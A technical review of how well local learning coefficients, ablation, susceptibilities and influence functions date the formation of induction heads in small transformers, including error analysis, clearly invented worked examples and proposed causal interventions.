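
Mean-ablating one induction head controls for redundancy because that head can no longer compensate for the other. When 1:7 is ablated, most of the model's remaining gain from context should come from 1:6, so the ICL score shows when 1:6 can support in-context learning by itself.

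Both methods date head 1:7 "several thousand steps" before head 1:6. This match is more informative than one between two whole-model curves because it concerns the order of two particular heads. A single date for the circuit can hide this gap, which is a large part of LM4, the 8,500-step stage in which most of the change in prefix matching occurs. The whole-model LLC has no boundary between the two heads.

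The two measurements are not exactly equivalent, because the LLC describes 1:6 while 1:7 is working normally, and the ICL score describes 1:6 after the researchers have disabled 1:7. If 1:7 can compensate for 1:6, disturbing 1:6 raises the loss less than it otherwise would. The LLC could then understate what 1:6 can do, just as ablating 1:6 alone could.

### Peaks, inflection points and completion

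The paper describes the match in two slightly different ways:

| | Each head separately | Both heads together |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | The LLC peaks when the ICL score drops | The LLC peak coincides with the ICL score |
| Figure caption | The inflection points of the LLC and the ICL score both put 1:7 first | The LLC's critical point coincides with the end of the ICL drop |

A peak is a critical point, where the curve is flat. An inflection point on an S-shaped curve is where it is steepest, usually near the midpoint of the change. Both descriptions can be correct, but they lead to different comparisons. Suppose the ICL score starts to fall at step 10,000, falls fastest at step 12,000 and levels off at step 14,000, while the LLC rises fastest at step 12,000 and peaks at step 14,000.

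| Point on the LLC curve | Point on the ICL curve | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 12,000 | Inflection, 12,000 | The dates coincide |
| Peak, 14,000 | End of drop, 14,000 | The dates coincide |
| Peak, 14,000 | Inflection, 12,000 | The LLC lags by 2,000 steps |
| Inflection, 12,000 | End of drop, 14,000 | The LLC leads by 2,000 steps |

The caption describes the result for both heads together more precisely. The LLC reaches its critical point when the ICL score stops falling, so the two methods give the same date for the circuit's completion. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues also interpret critical points as signs that some structure or behaviour has finished developing. In their account, a head's LLC rises to a peak while the head specialises rapidly, then falls while it refines what it has learned.

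The peak is therefore unsuitable as an early warning, because the model has already gained the ability by the time it occurs. A researcher watching a live training run would also need later checkpoints to confirm that the curve had peaked. The peak for 1:7 probably comes before the whole model's ICL score has finished falling, but only because 1:6 is still forming. An early warning would have to come from the start of the LLC's rise, and Wang and colleagues don't compare that with the start of the ICL drop.

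### How precise is the match?

Wang and colleagues give no step numbers or margins of error for the peaks, inflection points or ICL drops. They compare the curves by eye on a logarithmic axis that runs from about 100 to 50,000 steps, where misplacing a point by 1% of the plot's width changes a date near step 12,000 by almost 800 steps. A gap of several thousand steps between the heads should still be visible despite errors of that size, but a reader could easily miss a lead or lag of 1,000 steps between the LLC and the ICL score.

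The sampler's settings may also move the dates of the stage boundaries. When Wang and colleagues estimated the whole-model LLC on several other datasets, the fall during LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. They think this was probably because they had raised the constant in the estimate from 23 to 30, not because the datasets were different.

They can't check the estimates for transformers against known values. But they have some confidence in the order of the estimates, so a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true LLC. Dating a peak, however, requires the correct order of estimates for the same head at neighbouring checkpoints, where the true values may differ very little.

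The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, gives a less clear order. Measured for each head on the training data, it has a late peak for 1:7 and two peaks for 1:6. Someone who dated each head by its first peak could conclude that 1:6 formed first. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the second peak for 1:6 is a real event or caused by the measure's instability, and the traces on code were even noisier. The evidence that 1:7 formed first therefore rests on the LLC on code and the ablated ICL scores.

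### Where ablation and the LLC disagree

An appendix to the paper compares the weight-refined LLC with the zero, mean and resampling ablation scores of single heads over training. Unlike the ICL comparison, this one uses the average loss. Ablation and the LLC don't always separate the same heads:

| Head | Ablation scores | Weight-refined LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 (previous-token heads) | Rise in LM4 | Similar curves that differ from those of most other first-layer heads |
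| 0:5 (current-token head) | Rise from the end of LM2, peak in LM4 and then fall | Easier to distinguish than by ablation |
| 1:7 (induction head) | Rise clearly in LM4 | Groups with 1:6 |
| 1:6 (induction head) | Hard to distinguish from other heads | Groups with 1:7 |
| 0:0 (multigram head) | Looks like a distinct type until LM5 | Resembles the other multigram heads |

The current-token head attends almost entirely to the token at its own position. Its role is not fully understood, but later work on this model counts it as part of the induction circuit.

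For dating, the most important disagreement between the two methods is over head 1:6. Ablating 1:6 alone gives no clear formation date, but its LLC on code does, as does the ICL score with 1:7 ablated. The single-head ablation may fail because 1:7 compensates for the removal of 1:6, or because induction patterns in code contribute only a small part of the average loss. In either case, a better-chosen ablation experiment gives a date without the LLC.

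The previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 were already rising in LM3, but ablating these heads reduced performance more in LM4. The boundary at step 6,500 therefore comes before the model's increased dependence on them, although it roughly coincides with the change in their attention. The ablation scores were measured on ordinary text, so some of the later rise may come from the heads' roles outside induction.

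Of the three methods, resampling separated the head types most clearly, and by the end of training it ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC. Wang and colleagues considered the practical differences between the methods small and used mean ablation by default.

The LLC can also help find heads worth testing. Wang and colleagues used four clustering methods to group heads by the shape and size of their LLC curves. When the second layer was split into two groups, three of the methods separated 1:6 and 1:7 from the rest, and the fourth put two bracket-matching heads with them. Clustering could reduce the number of heads that need ablating, though it doesn't date the circuit. With only eight curves per layer, the standard measures of clustering quality worked poorly, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye.

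### A predicted change in the multigram heads

In the same study, the researchers used a refined LLC to suggest a change in how heads in the two layers cooperate to predict multigrams, then tested it by patching. The change does not concern induction, but this is the closest the study comes to using the LLC to make a prediction.

A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams. Wang and colleagues trained one and used its predictions, instead of the next tokens in the data, as the target when they estimated each head's LLC in the two-layer model. This restricts the LLC to what a one-layer model could have learned. The resulting curves were similar to those on the ordinary data early in training but began to diverge around LM3. The LLC on the one-layer target started to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer, while it rose for those in the second.

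This was surprising because ablation suggested that the first-layer heads predicted multigrams throughout training. The researchers proposed that these heads were ceasing to predict some simple multigrams and starting to supply information to the second layer, which could then predict more complex ones. Examples from ablation at steps 8,500 and 50,000 also suggested that the heads' role had changed, so the hypothesis drew on both ablation and the LLC.

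They tested this hypothesis by path patching the bracket-matching head 1:5, and the loss on nested brackets began to rise at about the predicted time. They also tested sentences with simple parentheses. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell in LM2 and began to rise again in LM4.

The result for simple parentheses complicates this. Head 1:5 should be able to match them without help, and by the end of LM5 the patch had little effect on them. During LM4, however, the patch worsened performance on these sentences too, so its effect was not specific to nested brackets when the change was supposed to happen. The prediction also covered a broad period rather than a specific training step, so a small timing error could not have contradicted it. The test supports using the LLC to decide where and roughly when to look, but it does not measure a lead time.

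### Other training runs and a larger model

Wang and colleagues trained the two-layer model three more times, with different initial weights:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Second | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| Third | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| Fourth | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Only the fourth run has a second pair of induction heads whose order can be compared. For the new runs, the paper shows LLC curves and clusters but not ICL scores with the opposite head ablated. The agreement on order therefore comes from one pair of heads in one run. The grouping of heads by their LLC curves carried over to the new runs, with some exceptions.

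Some of the runs had no LM3 because the LLC of the whole model had no period of decline. Hoogland and colleagues had found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs, and the different sampler settings might explain this difference. At least one previous-token head and one induction head still formed in every run, so an induction circuit can evidently form without the two boundaries that mark the start and end of LM3 in the original run. The LLCs of the multigram heads were more consistent and began to fall after LM2 in every run.

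The researchers also applied refined LLCs to Pythia 70M, comparing each head's LLC on code with its LLC on the Pile, a large collection of text. One head in layer 2 stood out, and its attention pattern showed that it was the model's only previous-token head. In layer 3, the heads had split into two groups by the end of training. Prefix matching showed that all but one of the heads in the group with relatively high LLCs on code were induction heads. Refined LLCs can therefore pick out the circuit's heads in more than one architecture. The Pythia experiment didn't include ablation over training, so it doesn't test whether LLCs and ablation give the same dates for the circuit's formation.

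In larger models, a comparison like that of heads 1:6 and 1:7 would also have to account for heads that change roles. Xu found that most of the induction heads in three fully trained models had appeared within about the first 1% of training, but the circuit may have first formed in heads that later stopped performing induction.

All the comparisons between refined LLCs and ablation come from this one study, and most of its authors work at Timaeus, the organisation that also developed the whole-model stages. Independent researchers could repeat the main test without new theory, but they would need two or more induction heads in each run, closely spaced checkpoints, and a rule, set before they look at the curves, for choosing the peak and the end of the drop.

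### Dates from susceptibilities

Later work on the two-layer model uses a related quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how a head responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, defined it and showed how it relates to the refined LLC. For a head $C$ and a particular next token in its context, it is approximately proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\lambda(q_{\delta h},C)-\hat\lambda(q,C)}{\delta h},$$

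where $\hat\lambda(q,C)$ is the head's LLC on the training data $q$, and $q_{\delta h}$ is the same data with that token made slightly more likely in that context. The susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes as the pattern becomes more common.

In practice, the researchers sample small changes to the weights and measure how the loss on the token varies with the average loss. If changes to a head that increase the average loss also make the token less likely, the susceptibility is negative and the head supports that prediction. A positive value means the head suppresses it. In four training runs, the second-largest pattern of variation in the susceptibilities separated the induction circuit, including the current-token head, from the other heads.

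*Embryology of a Language Model* follows these values over training and compares their timing with earlier measurements of the same circuit:

| Measure | Slow change begins | Faster change |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility to induction patterns | About step 2,000 | Starts some time before step 10,000 |
| K-composition | About step 2,000 | Slope changes near step 8,500 |
| Prefix matching and ICL score | – | Mostly in LM4, steps 8,500–17,000 |

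Like K-composition, susceptibility begins to change thousands of steps before most of the improvement in the ICL score. This may be an early signal, but it is hard to interpret. The values start slightly negative and increase in both layers, and under the paper's sign convention an increase means less support or more suppression. At the end of training, the induction circuit supports induction patterns, while the other heads tend to suppress them. The rising curves may therefore reflect the timing of the whole network's response to repeated text as much as that of heads 1:6 and 1:7.

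The slow change could also have an unrelated cause. The study counts a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token normally follows the first at most 5% of the time. This excludes common pairs, but a longer familiar sequence could still help the model predict the second token without induction.

The same study also maps tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together. Induction patterns became clearly separate from other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The share of their variation along the direction associated with the circuit rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between those checkpoints. This is consistent with the circuit forming mainly during LM4, but two maps 8,500 steps apart can't show whether it formed early or late in that stage.

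Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after an ablation. A susceptibility curve therefore can't replace an ablation curve, even when both identify the same circuit.

Influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model, could provide another date for the circuit's formation. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a Bayesian version that can be calculated at any point in training, not only once the model has reached a minimum. But an influence study doesn't necessarily date the circuit independently of other measures. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* starts the formation window when a head's attention score rises above a noise level of about 0.1, and calculates influence only inside that window.

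*Patterning* (2026) provides experimental evidence that susceptibilities track the circuit's development. The researchers trained 16 small models, using four weightings of the induction tokens in the training loss and four sets of initial weights for each weighting. Quadrupling these tokens' normal weight made the susceptibility to induction patterns rise sooner and the previous-token and induction heads develop sooner. Giving the tokens no weight made the susceptibilities about ten times smaller than normal. The comparison doesn't establish whether the susceptibilities or the heads changed first within a run.

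## Testing whether one signal leads the other

Whether the LLC leads or lags the induction circuit depends on the gap between their dates in the same training run. Testing this requires comparable points on the two curves and an estimate of the uncertainty in that gap.

### Matching the events

Researchers should compare onset with onset and completion with completion. A stage boundary doesn't quite match either, because the curve is flat there and the next change hasn't begun. On the invented attention curve used earlier, the flat point at step 8,000 comes 2,000 steps before the 10% onset, so comparing one signal's flat point with the other's onset would create an apparent lead of 2,000 steps.

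Applying the same percentages to both curves is safer. The LLC rises by 8.62 in LM4, so its onset would be the step where it has risen by 10% of that, or 0.86, and its completion the step where it has risen by 90%, or 7.76. The researcher can mark the same 10% and 90% points on the curve of the induction heads' ablation effect. Both measurements should also cover the same heads and the same kind of text, and the researcher should fix all these choices before looking at the curves.

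### Sources of error

If a researcher saves a checkpoint every $h$ steps and dates each event by the first checkpoint past a cut-off, each date is late by up to $h$ steps. The gap between two dates can therefore be wrong by up to $h$ steps in either direction. This error has a standard deviation of about $h/\sqrt{6}$, or about 200 steps for checkpoints 500 steps apart.

The average lateness cancels out if both dates come from the same checkpoints. But estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute, so a researcher might estimate it every 1,000 steps and ablate heads every 250. The LLC dates would then be 500 steps late on average and the ablation dates 125, so the LLC would appear to lag by 375 steps even if both signals changed at the same step.

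Smoothing also shifts the measured dates, because it spreads a sudden change over more steps, making the onset earlier and the completion later. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, which fits a flexible curve through noisy points. They then calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time and look for places where it is closest to zero and below a small threshold. If only the LLC curve is smoothed, its onset will seem to lead.

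Using log time matters less. The slope against log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at a peak or trough. But at a boundary like the one at step 17,000, where the LLC only rises more slowly for a while, the flattest point can differ between the two scales.

Other choices shift every run in the same direction, so training more seeds doesn't reduce their effect. One is the sampler's settings, which may have moved the start of LM3 by about 1,000 steps in one reanalysis. Another is the ablation cut-off. On the invented attention curve, defining onset as 20% of the rise instead of 10% delays the onset by about 570 steps.

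### An example with five seeds

All the dates in this example are invented. A researcher trains the two-layer model from five seeds, saves checkpoints every 250 steps, and dates both onsets with the 10% rule. Before looking at the results, the researcher decides that an average gap of less than 1,000 steps is too small to matter.

| Seed | LLC onset | Ablation onset | Lag of the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
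| 1 | 8,500 | 9,000 | −500 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 9,250 | 9,000 | +250 |
| 4 | 8,500 | 9,250 | −750 |
| 5 | 7,750 | 8,000 | −250 |

The mean lag is −250 steps, which means that the LLC comes first by 250 steps on average. The five lags have a standard deviation of 395 steps, so a 95% confidence interval for the average lag is

$$-250 \pm 2.78\times\frac{395}{\sqrt{5}} = -250 \pm 491,$$

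where 2.78 is the value from Student's t-distribution for five runs. The interval runs from −741 to +241. It includes zero, so these runs don't show that the LLC leads. It also lies entirely within the 1,000-step margin, so the researcher can say that the two onsets coincide to within 1,000 steps, but nothing stronger.

An interval that includes zero does not show that two dates coincide, because very noisy data would also produce one. Even the claim that they coincide to within 500 steps would be too strong here, because a lead of 700 steps is still possible. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, 13 seeds would be enough to show a lead.

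The interval already covers most of the checkpoint-spacing error, which varies between runs, but not the error from the estimator's settings. If other reasonable settings put every LLC onset 500 steps earlier, the interval becomes −1,241 to −259, and the LLC seems to lead. Without a good reason to prefer either choice of settings, the researcher can't claim that one signal leads or that the two coincide to within 1,000 steps.

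### Boundaries found afterwards

A Gaussian process fitted to the whole LLC curve uses checkpoints on both sides of each boundary, so a live detector has to wait for checkpoints after the boundary. Someone watching the original run at step 6,500 would have seen the LLC stop rising, but couldn't have known whether it was about to fall, stay level or rise again.

Suppose a detector reports a boundary once the LLC has moved 0.5 away from its latest peak or trough. In LM3 the LLC fell by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Assuming a steady rate of change within each stage, the detector would report the step-6,500 boundary at about step 7,140, which cuts the warning before step 8,500 from 2,000 steps to about 1,360. It would report the step-8,500 boundary at about step 8,990, roughly 500 steps after the onset of prefix matching that coincides with that boundary. A lower threshold would give faster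 reports, but also more false ones from noise in the estimates.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) describes the LLC method as retrospective and explains how to score a real forecast. The event to be forecast is the first time a model passes a fixed test of ability. The forecaster sees only the measurements so far and may raise one alarm. The lead is the time from the alarm to the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the forecaster raises an alarm, out of those in which the ability never appears.

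Howe applied this to 45 small transformers trained on an artificial language. Thirty differed only in their random seeds. The other fifteen could not learn induction, ten because their training data contained no repeated passages and five because they had only one layer. The event occurred when a model's advantage on repeated text was at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

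In all 30 ordinary runs, the alarm came before the event, with a median lead of 975 steps. The events occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm based on the training loss ordered the runs equally well (rank correlation 0.977 for both), but its median lead was only 50 steps. A high correlation between LLC dates and circuit dates across seeds would therefore not show that the LLC gives early warning.

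The runs without induction turned out to be essential. Howe also designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token helps the model even without any repetition:

| Alarm | Language | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | Simple | 0 of 10 | 975 steps |
| Previous-token score | Trap | 10 of 10 | – |
| Previous-token score and early copying | Trap | 0 of 10 | 1,900 steps |

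Natural text probably resembles the trap language in this respect, given the early n-gram role of heads 0:1 and 0:4. The attention of these heads alone would therefore be an unreliable warning sign. The LLC, which Howe did not test, could be even less reliable, because any large change in the model can affect it.

The lead, measured in steps, varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the event. Howe then fixed a range for the event, between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm date, and tested it on five runs with a new learning rate, where all five events fell within the range. Comparisons between runs with different settings should therefore use the ratio of two dates as well as the difference.

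Howe found the same order in the public Pythia models. At about 1.1 billion tokens, their previous-token score was already 0.37, but their induction score was only 0.02. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score had reached 0.93. Because there is only one run for each configuration, these models can show the order of events but not how well the alarm predicts differences between seeds. The previous-token score also measures one part of the circuit, so its rise before the finished ability is less surprising than an early signal from a measure designed without knowledge of the circuit.

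### Other proposed early signals

The participation ratio, which Xu measured in three larger models, comes closer to this because measuring it doesn't require specifying what the head does. In the ten induction heads Xu sampled from the finished circuits, the ratio rose one or two checkpoints before selectivity reached 50. For previous-token heads, the lead was zero. But Xu compares the first clear rise in the participation ratio with a fixed and fairly high cut-off for selectivity, so part of the lead may only reflect the time selectivity takes to reach that cut-off after it starts rising.

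*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tested whether the spectrum of a head's weights (the pattern of their eigenvalues) could identify the future previous-token head before it formed. The researchers had committed to this test in advance and used 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. They found that the spectrum could not reliably identify the head. The typical head's spectrum did change markedly, but only after the circuit had formed, and over a much longer period.

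*Influence functions* offer a test closer to the LLC, because the Bayesian version also comes from sampling weights around a checkpoint. It measures whether the losses on two tokens rise and fall together as the weights vary. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, influence should change sharply when the model is moving between two configurations. If $p$ is the probability of the new configuration, the part of the influence that comes from the transition is proportional to

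$$p(1-p).$$

This peaks at $p = 0.5$, so a peak in influence should be compared with the midpoint of the change in the heads, not its end. It also reaches 36% of its maximum by $p = 0.1$, when a head score that rose in proportion to $p$ would have covered only 10% of its rise. Influence should therefore seem to start rising before the head score, even if both measures reflect the same transition.

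The researchers checked this by training a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. Influence between repeated tokens in unrelated sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while influence between tokens that did not repeat stayed low. According to the text, the heads' induction score rose just before influence did, but according to the figure caption, they rose together. Influence does not rise first in either account, and the researchers do not estimate the gap.

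Howe's experiments on grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, also show that an apparent lead can be misleading. A spectral measure computed without labels seemed to lead generalisation by 34,200 steps. In a follow-up test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised false alarms in runs that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to training, not the approach of generalisation.

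### Moving the circuit's formation

Even a precisely measured lead could come from two unrelated processes that happen to occur in that order. A stronger test is to change when the circuit forms and check whether the date of the other signal changes too. Olsson and colleagues did this in 2022 to test whether induction heads cause the sudden improvement in in-context learning.

The "smeared key" models have blended keys, which let a single layer form an induction head. The researchers trained one-layer and two-layer versions in the same way as their ordinary small models.

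If induction heads were responsible for most of the gain from context, the one-layer model should now show the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and the two-layer model might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model did learn to use context, and the two-layer model learned to do so sooner.

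Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms could also contribute. They trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the dates would vary between seeds. Still, the experiment is a good template for testing the LLC because it targets one requirement of the circuit instead of speeding up training in general.

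Estimating the LLC at every snapshot of such runs could distinguish between three explanations for a boundary near the circuit's formation:

| What the boundary reflects | Two layers, smeared keys | One layer, smeared keys | One layer, ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads forming | Moves earlier with the heads | Appears when the heads form | Absent |
| Previous-token heads forming | Follows any previous-token heads, not the induction heads | Appears only if previous-token heads form | Appears only if previous-token heads form |
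| Other learning, such as common short sequences | Stays near its usual date | Can appear at a different time from the heads | Can appear without induction heads |

The ordinary one-layer model is the control, because it can't form the induction circuit. If it has a matching boundary, that boundary can't be specific to induction. Hoogland and colleagues have already studied the LLC in one-layer models, so this part would need little new work.

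Suppose smeared keys moved the onset of the induction heads' ablation effect from step 8,500 to step 5,000. If the boundary at step 6,500 is a true precursor and shifts in proportion to the onset, it should move to about step 3,800. If it stays at step 6,500, it will come 1,500 steps after the onset instead of 2,000 steps before it, and it probably reflected something else.

Smeared keys change the loss landscape itself, so a change in the LLC curve could come from the new architecture and not from the earlier circuit, much as Howe's spectral measure detected the intervention. A useful extra control would blend each key with the key five positions back, which adds the same number of weights but doesn't supply the one-token shift that induction needs.

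### Moving it with data

Changing the training data provides a control that keeps the two-layer architecture. *Patterning* gave induction tokens different weights in the training loss, and a weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. It also affected the model's response to other patterns, such as word endings and numbers. The researchers measured susceptibilities on the original data in every run, so the measurement method didn't depend on the token weights.

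The experiment has most of what a test of the LLC would need, including four seeds for each weighting, but the researchers report no LLC curves for it. The susceptibility curves are too coarse to show a short lead. They also used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight, so the intervention is not independent of the geometric measure. A simpler rule, such as reweighting every token that completes a repeated pair, would avoid this.

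*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used a rule of this kind, but only for 500 steps at a time. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model six times with the same initial weights and data order. In five of the runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four, using a different window each time. Induction heads formed at about step 7,000 in the unmodified run and as early as step 5,000 with a late window. Early windows delayed the heads or stopped them from forming stably.

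This design is good for testing whether one signal leads the other because the runs are identical until the intervention begins. If the LLC boundary marks a change that must happen before the heads form, it should also move when intervening in a late window makes the heads form earlier. The researchers measured influence only in the unmodified run, up to step 6,000. Those measurements helped predict which windows would speed up the heads' formation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the influence curve would also have moved.

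Batch size and context length are easier to change, and the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts how far the circuit's onset should move. Models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, so they provide another control. But these changes affect everything the model learns. If the LLC boundary moved by the same proportion, all of training might just have slowed down.

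### Timing and causation

An LLC boundary could come before the circuit in every run without causing it. For example, the model might learn to use positions, which changes the LLC and later makes induction possible. Timing can also lead us to miss a real cause, because a cause can act long before any curve shows it, as in the steady accumulation that *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes.

Hoogland and colleagues' change of title from "Drives" to "and" matters because "Drives" implies causation. Even under the old title, though, their abstract reported only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model.

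The idea that the LLC drives development is also unclear, because the LLC is calculated from the weights and the data and can't change unless one of them does. A more testable claim is that, among solutions with the same loss, training tends towards those with a lower LLC. The free-energy formula predicts this for Bayesian learning, but it is only a hypothesis for ordinary training.

*Patterning* tested this claim on transformers that classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking that the parentheses were properly nested or by checking only that there were equal numbers of each kind. *Patterning* added examples that were almost properly nested, which raised the LLC of the nesting solution but barely changed that of the counting solution. All 100 new models trained on the modified data learned to count, whereas some models trained on the original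 data had learned nesting.

The researchers designed a second set of examples to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting more. The models then shifted towards nesting, with average accuracy on strings that distinguish the two rules rising from 31% to 50%. The shift therefore matched the measured change in the LLCs, although the researchers had predicted a different change.

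This is better causal evidence than a match between two curves, but it concerns which solution a model learns, not when. The added examples also change the training gradients directly, so they could favour one rule for reasons unrelated to the LLC. The induction experiments have the same problem, because reweighting the repeated tokens changes both the loss landscape and how much learning induction lowers the loss.
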